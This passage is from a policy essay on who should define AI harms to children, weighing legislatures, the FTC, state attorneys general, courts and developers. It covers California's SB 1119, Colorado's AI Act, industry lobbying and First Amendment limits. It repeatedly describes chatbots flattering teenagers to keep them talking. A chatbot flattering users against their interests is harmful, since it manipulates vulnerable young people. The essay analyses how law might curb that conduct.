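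In the invented example, an official who could not afford specialists might have an uncertainty of 8 instead of 4. The loss with lag would rise from 7 to 11, and the developer would be the better choice. So the size and skill of New York's new AI unit could matter as much as the powers in the state's chatbot law. Regulating flattery takes people who can test whether a company's latest model still flatters 14-year-olds, as well as lawyers to draft the regulation.

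### How long rulemaking takes

An official can be fast or extremely slow depending on the procedure, as the FTC's experience shows. In 1975 Congress passed the Magnuson-Moss Act, which required the agency to do much more than the usual publishing of a draft, taking of comments and giving of reasons for rules against unfair or deceptive practices. Anyone can now request an oral hearing, and affected companies may be able to cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Congress added more steps in 1980.

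Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, measured how long the agency took to turn proposals into final rules:

| Type of FTC rulemaking | Number | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving rules that predate the 1975 procedures | 10 | 2.9 years |
| New rules under the 1975 procedures | 7 | 5.6 years |
| Amendments under the 1975 procedures | 9 | 5.3 years |
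| Rules that Congress exempted from those procedures, 1993–2009 | 12 | 287 days |

The FTC also spent an average of almost nine years on six proposals it never finished. Its rules on consumer credit and used cars each took nearly nine years.

The exempted rules followed the ordinary federal procedure, and half of them took about 190 days or less. One implemented the 1998 law on children's online privacy. The FTC received 132 comments on that rule, held a workshop with 32 panellists and finished in 190 days. Its 2002 revision of the telemarketing rule drew 64,000 comments and took 364 days. So giving the public a serious chance to object doesn't have to add five years.

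The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. Congress had told the FTC fairly precisely what the exempted rules should cover, which makes them easier to write than a general rule on unfairness. Lubbers also measured rules under the 1975 procedures from the early notice, which those procedures require, but measured ordinary rules from the proposal, because the early notice is voluntary for them. The rule on protecting financial customers' data took 289 days from the proposal but 623 days from the first notice. Even that is less than a third of the average under the 1975 procedures.

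The FTC has since changed its own version of the process. The American Action Forum's *Primer* warned that the changes might make it less transparent and less fair. But the FTC cannot remove the steps Congress wrote into the statute.

The model's earlier figures assumed that a decider could revise a definition instantly, so these delays increase the losses. If an official relies on the evidence available when a rule was proposed, each year spent finishing it adds 2 to the loss. An ordinary rulemaking of 287 days adds about 1.6, which raises the official's loss from 7 to 8.6. A legislature's loss rises from 13 to 14.5 if it needs nine months to pass a bill, as New York's did for its chatbot law. The 1975 procedures would add about 11 to the official's loss, for a total of 18, and an official following them would struggle to revise anything every two years.

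On those figures, the FTC would be the worst choice, even though it knows more than the legislature. If Congress wanted the FTC to define AI harms, it would have to exempt the agency from the 1975 procedures, as it did for children's privacy.

### SB 976 in California

A state attorney general can be slow even under a simpler procedure. SB 976, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, bars online platforms from giving children addictive feeds and certain other features without a parent's consent. The attorney general has until January 1, 2027 to write regulations on how companies should check ages and obtain that consent.

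The office published its proposal on May 15, 2026, about 20 months after the law passed. According to the California Department of Justice's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026), the office was still reviewing the responses after the usual 45-day comment period, and the state's legal check of the final version can take up to 30 working days. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the attorney general would have had to submit the final version by about mid-November.

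Most of the time therefore went into preparing the draft. That may be reasonable, since age checks raise hard questions about privacy and accuracy, but legislators had already decided which features were harmful. An attorney general who also decided that, as AB 1709 allows, might need longer. The April 2026 draft of SB 1119 would have given the attorney general's office until January 2028 to write its regulations, about 16 months after the bill became law.

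### Colorado's AI Act

In Colorado the legislature caused most of the delay. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, with a start date of February 1, 2026. Companies criticised it heavily. Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular session or a special session in 2025, so they postponed the start to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated*. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement that starts on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The original act never took effect, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*.

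The new law also requires less of companies. It drops the duty of care and the requirements to run risk management programmes and assess a system's impact, as Duball reported in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. Companies mostly have to disclose how they use AI in important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. A person who gets a bad result can ask for a human review. Better technical advice might have helped legislators, but much of the argument was about how much to demand of companies, which no expert could settle for them.

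The attorney general moved quickly once legislators had decided. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news article (葉, 2026), reports that the office published draft rules on August 11, less than three months after Polis signed the replacement. The law covers a system if its output "materially influences" a decision. The draft addressed that phrase, which determines much of the law's reach, and the office asked for views on a low and a high threshold. If a bank employee glances at a model's ranking of loan applicants before deciding, the choice of threshold could determine whether the law applies.

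The office revised its draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a letter for the hearing, Crenshaw (2026) acknowledged that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, had already won some helpful changes, but asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the compliance deadline. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The complaint is partly fair, though it comes from a business lobby with an obvious interest in delay. Companies cannot build a system for human review in a few weeks, and the attorney general's promise doesn't bind the office.

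Even if the official acts quickly, a lawsuit may delay enforcement further. The AI developer xAI has challenged the law in court and, according to LawFuel, has 28 days after the rules become final to ask a judge to block it. The state cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.

### Against the pace of AI

The times below are only a rough guide to who can keep up, because some run until a decision and others until a law takes effect.

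| Change | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI begins to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update | Release, April 25, 2025 | April 28, 2025 | 3 days |
| OpenAI confirms Astra's critical hacking ability | First warning, August 7, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 25 days |
| FTC writes a rule under the ordinary procedure | Proposal | Final rule | 287 days on average |
| California replaces its companion chatbot law | First law signed, October 2025 | Second law signed, September 2026 | 11 months |
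| California writes the SB 976 regulations | Law signed, September 2024 | Deadline, January 2027 | 27 months |
| Colorado brings an AI law into effect | First act signed, May 2024 | January 2027 | 31 months |
| New Mexico wins its nuisance case against Meta | Suit filed, December 2023 | August 2026 | 32 months |
| FTC writes a rule under the 1975 procedures | Proposal | Final rule | 5.6 years on average |

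None of the public deciders could have matched OpenAI's 25 days on Astra. The fastest of the FTC's twelve ordinary rules, on labels for recycled oil, took 64 days. Both Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face came while California's attorney general was still working on the age-check rules. Anthropic's five versions of its safety framework took 134 days, less than most of the FTC's ordinary rules.

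But some definitions can stay current when new models arrive. A ban on chatbots flattering children will probably still make sense in 2028, whatever chatbot they use. SB 53's computing threshold will go out of date sooner, as training becomes more efficient.

With the invented figures, the best choice depends on how fast the right definition moves. If it moves slowly, with a variance of 0.5 a year instead of 2, the expected losses are 10 for the legislature, 5.5 for the official and about 10.1 for the developer, though an official with a bias of 2.5 would do slightly worse than the legislature. If it moves quickly, with a variance of 8, the losses are 25 for the legislature, 13 for the official and 11 for the developer, despite the developer's bias. The developer starts to do better than the official at a variance of about 5.7. A legislature could therefore write its own ban on flattery and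 leave the computing threshold to an official, but for the fastest-moving risks even a good official may be so slow that the developer's own definition is still needed.

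## Capture by industry and control by politicians

In the delegation model, a decider's bias is a fixed number, but in practice other people can change it. *Capture* occurs when a decider comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Political control* occurs when whoever is in office uses the definition of harm to serve a party or a cause. Capture usually makes a definition laxer, while political control can make it laxer or stricter.

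### Why industries often win

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of capture. A favourable rule is worth a lot to a few companies and costs each member of the public very little, so only the companies organise.

Suppose a ban on flattery would cost the chatbot's maker $6 million in revenue. The company could sensibly spend several million dollars fighting it. The flattery does $10 million of harm to some of a million teenagers, but no parent knows in advance which ones. Each family's expected loss is therefore $10, which is hardly enough to justify writing to a legislator.

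Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Farmers wanted heavy trucks, while railways wanted to keep them off the roads. Limits were higher in states where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. The limits depended on the strength of each lobby as well as on road quality.

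Later evidence on industry capture was more mixed. Sam Peltzman argued in 1976 that even a friendly regulator will not give an industry everything it wants, because a politician who did so would lose consumers' votes. The Civil Aeronautics Board protected established American airlines from new competitors for decades. In the late 1970s its chairman, Alfred Kahn, began to remove those protections, and in 1978 Congress passed a law ending them, although most large airlines objected.

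Job offers from industry don't always make officials more lenient either. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Those who later joined law firms that defend companies had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to advertise their skill. The researchers found some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

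An industry can also capture an honest official by controlling what the official knows. In *Rulemaking in the Shade* (2011), Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Before the agency published a draft, companies and their trade groups contacted it more than a hundred times as often as public interest groups did. Industry also sent about four-fifths of the formal comments. An official who hears mostly from engineers at the regulated companies may adopt their view of what is practical without any bribe or threat. AI officials would be at least as vulnerable to this influence, because developers hold most of the test results and conversation records.

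Companies are sometimes right, so not every industry victory is capture. Carpenter and Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), ask for evidence that a rule moved away from the public interest and that the industry intended and caused the move.

### How SB 1119 changed

SB 1119 is a good case for that test because several drafts and many of the lobbyists' arguments are public. In a letter to legislators on April 14, 2026, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other business groups called defining harm "one of the most important, and difficult, tasks ahead".

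The March draft listed four covered harms. The Chamber accepted that financial harm, privacy and discrimination were familiar legal categories, but it suggested wording to tie the last two to existing law. It objected much more strongly to severe emotional harm to "a reasonable child". It argued that companies, auditors and courts would have to imagine how a child of a certain age would react to a chatbot, even though children's resilience varies widely.

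The table compares the Chamber's position with three versions of the bill.

| Subject | Chamber, April | March draft | June draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy harm | Tie it to existing law | Intrusion on a reasonable expectation of privacy | Intrusion on rights the law already protects | Same as June |
| Discrimination harm | Tie it to existing law | Discrimination on eight listed grounds | Discrimination that is already illegal | Same as June |
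| Emotional harm | Too subjective to apply | Severe and foreseeable harm to a reasonable child | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Duty to reduce risks | Impossible to foresee every harm | Risks found in the company's assessment | Any reasonably foreseeable risk | Risks found in the company's assessment |
| Audit rules | Legislature should write them | Attorney general writes them | Attorney general writes them | Legislature wrote them |
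| Punitive damages | Excessive | Available | Available | Removed |

The new wording on privacy and discrimination is almost exactly what the Chamber proposed. Another group could have asked for the same thing, so the match alone doesn't prove influence, but the timing and a committee analysis are better evidence. Legislators agreed to the change within a week of the letter. *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the matching bill in the other house, lists the change among a set of amendments and states that most of them were "responsive to the industry coalition's concerns".

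The change to the definition of discrimination is hard to judge. California's main civil rights law for businesses protects some groups that the March draft left out, such as people who speak a particular language, but it usually requires proof that the business discriminated on purpose. If patterns in the training data led a chatbot to steer girls away from engineering, the March draft would arguably have covered it, but the enacted law might not. The public therefore probably lost some protection in exchange for a definition that companies can look up.

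The same April amendments also contained a defeat for industry. The Chamber had complained about having to reduce every risk that a company's own assessment identified. Legislators broadened the duty to cover any foreseeable risk to children, whether or not the assessment mentioned it, as Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, had asked. The final law went back to the narrower duty. A company therefore has no duty under that provision to reduce a risk its assessment overlooks, which weakens its incentive to look carefully.

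Most of industry's other gains came after June. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), legislators amended the bill on August 17 and again on August 28, three days before the final vote. The committee's explanation dates from April, so it can't show who was responsible for these changes. One of them, requiring an audit every two years instead of every year, had support from both sides, since Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, had also asked for it.

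Industry groups also objected to the wording on flattery. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the business coalition complained that "sycophantic" was pejorative and subjective, and asked for a ban on specific, identifiable conduct. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, called the term too vague to follow. The final ban on "excessive praise or flattery" is closer to what both groups wanted. Violations are also easier for a prosecutor to prove, so the industry's criticism may have improved the law.

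Children's groups failed to broaden the general definition. The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego wanted it to cover "substantial" emotional harm as well as severe harm, and Children Now raised a similar objection. The groups had more success with the list of forbidden behaviours. Children Now had asked legislators to deal with chatbots that seem friendly or romantic, and the committee's staff suggested borrowing from New York's bill. The enacted text covers simulated romantic interest, claims of a special understanding of the child, and encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, none of which was on the June list.

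OpenAI also lobbied in its own name. It wrote to Governor Newsom about the bill, defending memory, which lets a chatbot use earlier conversations, as "integral" to a safe product for teenagers. Under the March draft, a child's conversations would have been deleted within 48 hours by default. The final law only turns off memory by default, and it exempts information needed to keep the child safe. The week before the bill passed, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about it, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety*, which cites Politico. A parent whose child had been hurt could also write to Newsom, but would find it harder to speak to him.

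Under Carpenter and Moss's test, SB 1119 shows strong industry influence but only partial capture. Companies won most on audits, damages and the duty to reduce risks, issues that few voters follow. They failed to remove emotional harm from the definition, and the list of forbidden behaviours grew. Stigler's theory helps explain these setbacks if bereaved parents count as a concentrated interest. Losing a child gives them a stronger stake in the law than any company has, and legislators named the law after one of their children.

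The law's audits may still leave the state dependent on companies for information. The company chooses and pays its auditor, who must certify the results under penalty of perjury. But the attorney general normally sees a summary submitted by the company, which states that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general needs cause to request the full report, and a reassuring summary may leave out the facts that would establish it.

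Companies had accepted even less the year before. The official analysis of *SB 243* (2025), California's first companion chatbot law, records that the bill also began with independent audits and that legislators removed them. TechNet, a technology trade group, said the removal followed discussions with industry. The industry's victory was temporary, because audits returned in SB 1119 within a year.

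### OpenAI's ballot measure

Companies can also try to write a definition before legislators do. In California, anyone who collects enough signatures can put a proposed law to the voters. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had each planned a ballot measure on children and AI. On January 9, 2026, they announced a joint one, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*.

The alliance between OpenAI and Common Sense Media was unexpected. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar bill that Common Sense Media co-sponsored in 2025, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Newsom vetoed that bill, AB 1064.

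The measure required companies to assess and reduce risks of "severe harm" to children, which it defined as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The flattering chatbot's maker could have left lost sleep, falling grades and lost friendships out of its assessment. Under SB 1119, the company must at least evaluate physical harm of any severity and consider whether the emotional harm is severe.

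Other parts of the measure went further than its definition of harm, requiring reasonable steps against content that encourages eating disorders and against chatbots that promote isolation from family or simulate some kinds of romance. So critics overstated their case when they said it ignored emotional dependence, but their complaint about enforcement was stronger. Only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties, with penalties of up to $1,000 for an ordinary violation and $10,000 for a wilful one. SB 1119 allows $5,000 and $15,000 for each affected child, and also lets local prosecutors and injured families sue.

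Opponents also objected to who had negotiated the measure. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy complained that Common Sense Media had negotiated alone with OpenAI, leaving out groups that used to lobby alongside it. In March a coalition asked OpenAI to withdraw. In its letter, quoted by EPIC (2026), the coalition argued that a company with OpenAI's record "does not get to write the rules", noting that at least seven families had sued the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

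When Common Sense Media (2026) announced the measure in January, it named itself as the author, and its chief executive, Jim Steyer, presented the alliance as a way to get most of what he wanted for children. His argument was reasonable, since the governor had just vetoed his group's stricter bill and a ballot measure doesn't need the governor's signature. But a group that needs a partner's money and consent has to leave out whatever the partner won't accept.

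Bennett worried most about how hard the measure would be to change. Legislators could have amended it only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers and the governor's signature. A popular subject can get that many votes, since 39 of 40 senators and 64 of 80 Assembly members voted for SB 1119. But any amendment would also have had to be "consistent with and further the purposes of the measure", and a company could have argued in court that adding emotional harm changed the purpose. If the definition had been too narrow, it might have stayed that way for years.

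The sponsors had paused the campaign by April and halted it by July. Legislators still used the measure as a starting point for the law. SB 1119's bans on telling a child to "return frequently" and on soliciting gifts to maintain the relationship closely follow the measure's wording. Legislators kept much of the list of behaviours that OpenAI had accepted, but replaced the definition of harm.

### The FTC and "suppression of accuracy"

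Political control usually starts with a broad word already in the law. The FTC can act against "deceptive" practices, which it has long defined as those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It doesn't have to show that the practice injured anyone.

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The order cited Colorado's AI Act as an example, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results. On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy".

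If a company advertised a chatbot as an honest shopping adviser but secretly trained it to hide its sponsors' safety recalls, customers would have good reason to feel cheated, and the FTC could act under its usual test for deception. It is harder to decide what counts as accurate when a model predicts something uncertain or gives an opinion.

The bank's lending model shows why. In group B, it correctly flags 16 of the 20 people who would default and wrongly flags 16 who would repay. Suppose the bank makes the model more cautious about flagging group B, and it now flags eight defaulters and two people who would repay:

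| Measure for group B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters caught | 16 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Flags that are right | 16 of 32 | 8 of 10 |
| Applicants classified correctly | 80 of 100 | 86 of 100 |

The bank made the change for fairness, and the model now misses more defaulters. But its flags are more reliable, and it classifies more people correctly. An official who disliked the change could cite the first row and call it suppression of accuracy, while one who liked it could cite the other two rows. "Accuracy" needs a definition as much as "harm" does, and whoever defines it has a lot of power.

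The order's claim about Colorado was also weak. The act's duty of reasonable care did not require developers to falsify anything, and a developer could have responded by collecting better data or testing for errors. Colorado had already dropped that duty when the FTC published its proposal.

A policy statement has little legal force of its own. The FTC Act has no general clause that overrides state consumer laws, and since *Loper Bright* judges don't have to defer to the FTC's reading of "deceptive". But a company may not want to test that in court. If a state required it to correct a bias and the FTC suggested that the correction might be deceptive, its lawyers could reasonably advise it to correct the bias as little as possible.

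Defenders of the order can point out that Trump, unlike the FTC's commissioners, was elected. A president is entitled to set an agency's priorities, and all of them do. The order went further by indicating in advance what an expert agency should conclude about a disputed question of fact, and the commissioners were then supposed to use their expertise to justify that conclusion.

### Rytr and the removal of commissioners

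Congress designed the FTC to resist that kind of instruction. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to one party, and the statute lets a president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that limit on removal in 1935.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. Slaughter sued, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while her case continued, with three justices dissenting. This left the commission with no Democrats to vote against a decision or publish a dissent.

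If a president can remove commissioners over policy, the FTC's definition of harm can change with each election, or sooner. This makes the agency more accountable to voters, but it weakens one of the main reasons for giving the job to an agency. It would also make planning harder for companies, since a developer might spend a year complying with one administration's definition only for the next to consider its precautions deceptive.

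The Rytr case shows how quickly a definition of harm can be dropped. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce a detailed customer review from very little information. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool could fill the internet with fake reviews, and that some subscribers had generated thousands. The commissioners voted three to two to approve a settlement, and the final order that December barred Rytr from selling a service for writing reviews. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review any orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside that December.

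The reversal could be political control, capture or an honest correction. It followed an instruction from the White House and suited the AI industry. But Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against the case in 2024, before Trump's election. He argued then that a tool with lawful uses should not be illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud. His objection has some merit, since the FTC had not identified a particular fake review that misled a customer. The order lasted about a year, so it is a poor guide to what the FTC considers harmful.

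### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

A state attorney general can act with even fewer checks. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about chatbot answers that a conservative media group had collected. The group had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents on their record on antisemitism, and some had placed Trump last. Bailey, a Republican, suggested that such answers might be deceptive under Missouri's consumer protection law, and demanded internal records on how the companies designed their chatbots' answers.

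There is no correct ranking to check the answer against, because any ranking depends on how someone weighs speeches, policies and events. Bailey did not identify a consumer who had bought or lost anything because of the answer. Microsoft also received a letter, although its chatbot had apparently refused to rank the presidents at all. Companies have free-speech defences against such demands, but they still have to pay lawyers, and the cheapest response is to train the chatbot to avoid the subject.

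Politicians in both parties see harm in computer output on contested subjects. In June 2022 Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, urged Google to stop directing people who searched its maps for abortion clinics to centres that try to dissuade them from having an abortion. Her complaint was factual, since these centres do not provide abortions. A month later, 17 Republican attorneys general warned Google that they might investigate if it made the centres harder to find. The two sides defined the harm in opposite ways, and both could cite consumer protection.

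That conflict also limits the damage any one official can do. Missouri's definition doesn't bind New York, and a court in either state can reject it. But most developers offer much the same model everywhere, so an aggressive official in one state can affect what people see in the others.

### Which decider is most exposed

Political control is the greater danger for officials, especially a single attorney general who can open an investigation without persuading a colleague. In the invented example with lag, an official with a bias of 1 had an expected loss of 7. If politics raised the bias to 3, the expected loss would rise to 15, above the legislature's 13. The advantage of a well-informed official therefore depends on limiting political influence.

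Legislatures are more exposed to capture, although Stigler's theory is usually applied to agencies. When the FTC proposed strong rules on cigarettes and children's advertising, the industries went to Congress to defeat them. Legislators need donations and have little time, and a company can offer them money and ready-made wording. A party that controls the legislature can also write a politically slanted definition, but it needs a majority to pass it and has to publish the text.

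If developers define harm, the industry controls the definition without having to capture anyone. Politicians can also control developers by threatening their government contracts, as Anthropic found with the Defense Department. Courts are probably the least exposed to both industry and political pressure. Federal judges have their jobs for life and cannot seek out politically useful cases. But many state judges face elections, and companies can avoid some unfavorable rulings by settling the cases they expect to lose.

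One of the safeguards that have been tried is to fund someone whose job is to argue for the public. Many American states pay a consumer advocate to appear when regulators set electricity prices. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014) found that regulators allowed electricity companies lower profits in states that had such an advocate. Electricity prices are easier to measure than emotional harm, but in both cases each household has little at stake and the company has a lot. Children's groups acted as unpaid advocates on SB 1119. They helped to lengthen the bill's list of behaviours but had less success with its technical provisions.

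Publishing drafts and reasons also helps, though mostly by exposing influence. Anyone can trace the Chamber's wording into SB 1119 because the committee published its analysis. Publication did not prevent significant changes late in the session.

The requirement that the FTC prove substantial injury has been more effective against officials who act on their own values. It would be a serious obstacle to a case about a ranking of presidents, but it applies only to unfairness claims. Bailey and the FTC both turned to deception, which requires an official to show only that something would mislead people. To close this gap for AI, a legislature could bar officials from treating a chatbot's answer as deceptive without evidence that it contained a false factual claim and that a consumer relied on that claim.

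## What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". It limits state and federal officials, legislatures and courts, so it can invalidate a definition of harm even if that definition is well informed, up to date and free of industry influence. But it applies only to laws that restrict speech, and American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as speech.

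### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

The Supreme Court came closest to the question in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large social media platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for more analysis, but Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. In a footnote, she left open whether this applies to feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online".

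Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority but raised the harder case of a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let the tool determine which posts are hateful. She doubted whether a person with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice, but did not decide the question.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over a Florida teenager's suicide, the company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims, arguing that its chatbot's output was protected speech, like a film or a video game. Conway refused, citing Justice Barrett, and wrote that the company had not explained why words "strung together by an LLM" (large language model) are speech. But she also held that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties settled before an appeals court could review either point.

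*Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (Volokh, Lemley and Henderson, 2023) accepts that a program has no rights of its own, but argues that the developer who trains a model to answer in a certain way, the user who writes with its help, and the user who wants to read the answer all do. The reader's right has a strong precedent. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it, even though the foreign governments sending it had no First Amendment rights. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) also emphasises the people who read and hear what AI produces. It adds that speech the Constitution doesn't protect, such as false advertising, remains unprotected when a machine writes it.

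Salib replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody is speaking when a model produces text. A large model can produce almost any text, and its developer usually doesn't know what the model will tell a particular user, let alone mean it. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Austin and Levy turn a similar point into a general requirement that speakers know what they are saying when they say it. The flattering chatbot's developer would fail that test for any single reply, though it knows that its model tends to flatter.

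Neither argument fully answers the reader's claim. A teenager who asks a chatbot about abortion law is looking for ideas, whoever or whatever writes the answer. But a bathroom scale also gives people information they want, and few would call it a speaker. A right that belongs to readers probably protects some replies much more than others. An answer about a president's record is near the core of what the First Amendment protects, while a compliment designed to keep a 14-year-old online is far from it.

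### The feed as a mirror

The most detailed ruling of 2026 on this problem concerns California's SB 976, which stops platforms from showing children a feed based on their personal data unless a parent consents. In an earlier challenge by a trade group, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the First Amendment question depended on how each company's feed worked. Meta's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) therefore challenged the law as applied to Meta's own services, and Google and TikTok brought similar cases.

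On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block SB 976 (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026). Meta's system predicts how likely a user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, then combines those predictions into one score that ranks the posts. The companies argued that the resulting feed conveys a message, roughly "we think this will interest you". Davila thought the algorithm was filling in what "this" meant from the user's own behaviour. He called the feed "merely a mirror", since Meta shows someone cat videos because of that person's behaviour and not because of its executives' views on cats. A rule against hate speech is different, because people at the company decided that hate speech is bad, and SB 976 leaves them free to enforce that rule.

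The companies also relied on their users' rights. Davila answered that children can still search for anything on the platforms. EFF, the digital rights group, makes the opposite argument about AB 1709, California's newer law on addictive features. It calls recommendation systems the main tools people use to find speech and spread their own. Davila's answer seems too quick, because a teenager can't search YouTube's billions of videos for a singer she has never heard of.

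TikTok objected that Davila's reasoning would let a state "prohibit the New York Times from recommending news stories" to match readers' interests, according to MediaPost's *California Blasts Platforms' Bid To Block Algo Restrictions* (2026). The comparison is weaker because a newspaper chooses and edits the stories it recommends, but it could rank them in the same way TikTok ranks posts. Davila acknowledged that further evidence might change the result. MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported that by mid-September the companies were asking an appeals court to block the law.

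Davila's reasoning would weaken the case of the flattering chatbot's developer if the flattery came from training the model on whatever kept users talking. A developer that wrote a specification telling its model to be warm and encouraging would have a stronger claim that the replies expressed its own message. OpenAI's claim would have been weak in April 2025, because its Model Spec discouraged the flattery that its updated model produced. But a chatbot developer would have one advantage over a company that runs a feed, because a reply that the model is forbidden to write doesn't exist anywhere else, whereas a child who loses a feed can still find the same videos.

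### The flattery ban in court

If a judge decides that a chatbot's replies are not speech, a state needs only a rational reason to regulate them, and almost any law that protects children would pass. If they are speech, the judge must then decide whether the law is content-based. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a law is content-based if it singles out speech for its topic or message. SB 1119, California's companion chatbot law, forbids praise "disproportionate to the context". That rule is content-based because someone has to read a reply to tell whether it breaks the law. A one-hour limit on sessions is content-neutral because it applies regardless of what the chatbot says.

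How closely a judge examines a law depends on whether it is content-based or content-neutral. A content-based law normally faces *strict scrutiny*, which most laws fail. The government must prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest as well. A content-neutral law faces *intermediate scrutiny*, under which the government needs an important interest and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

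*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) shows how demanding strict scrutiny is, even when a state wants to protect children. California had banned the sale of violent video games to anyone under 18 and offered studies linking the games to aggression. The Supreme Court found that the studies showed a correlation at best, and that the state had not restricted equally violent cartoons. It also refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for children. States have more freedom to regulate sexual material, and in 2025 the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages.

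In the flattering chatbot case, California could easily show a compelling interest in teenagers' health. It would then need evidence that the flattery made teenagers lose sleep. Lonely teenagers might sleep badly anyway and also enjoy flattery, in which case removing the feature would not help anyone sleep. The company would point out that the ban also changes what the chatbot can tell the 995,000 teenagers who were not harmed.

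The argument would then turn to less restrictive measures. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down federal restrictions on sexually explicit cable channels, because Congress could have relied on households asking their cable company to block them. The chatbot company could likewise propose letting parents switch off the flattery, or the cheaper remedy of stopping it only after an hour's conversation. The FTC's cost-benefit test would favour this second option, but strict scrutiny would not necessarily do so, because the state could reply that it prevents $2 million less harm than removing the feature. The company's best evidence might be that legislators enacted a one-hour default limit on sessions in SB 1119 along with the ban on flattery, so it could ask why the limit was not enough.

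A law can also be too vague if it doesn't give people a reasonable opportunity to know what it forbids, or if it is so indefinite that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly to laws on speech, though they don't require perfect clarity. When YouTube complained that SB 976 never defined a "verified" parent, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California consulted a dictionary and found the word clear enough.

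An engineer can't learn from a dictionary definition of flattery how much a chatbot may praise a mediocre essay, though "brilliant" is probably too much and "a promising start" is probably acceptable. A court might still uphold the ban on flattery because its core meaning is clear, as courts often do when a law uses ordinary words. New York's ban on "sycophancy" is at greater risk of being struck down. If a girl asks whether she was right to stop speaking to a friend and the chatbot says yes, nobody can call that answer sycophantic without deciding whether she was right.

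### When an official has open discretion

Under the First Amendment, a law that gives an official open-ended power over speech can be challenged before anyone abuses it. Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on public pavements. He could refuse a permit or attach any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge this power without first applying for a permit, and ruled 4–3 against the city. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of him, and a court would struggle to determine whether a refusal was revenge.

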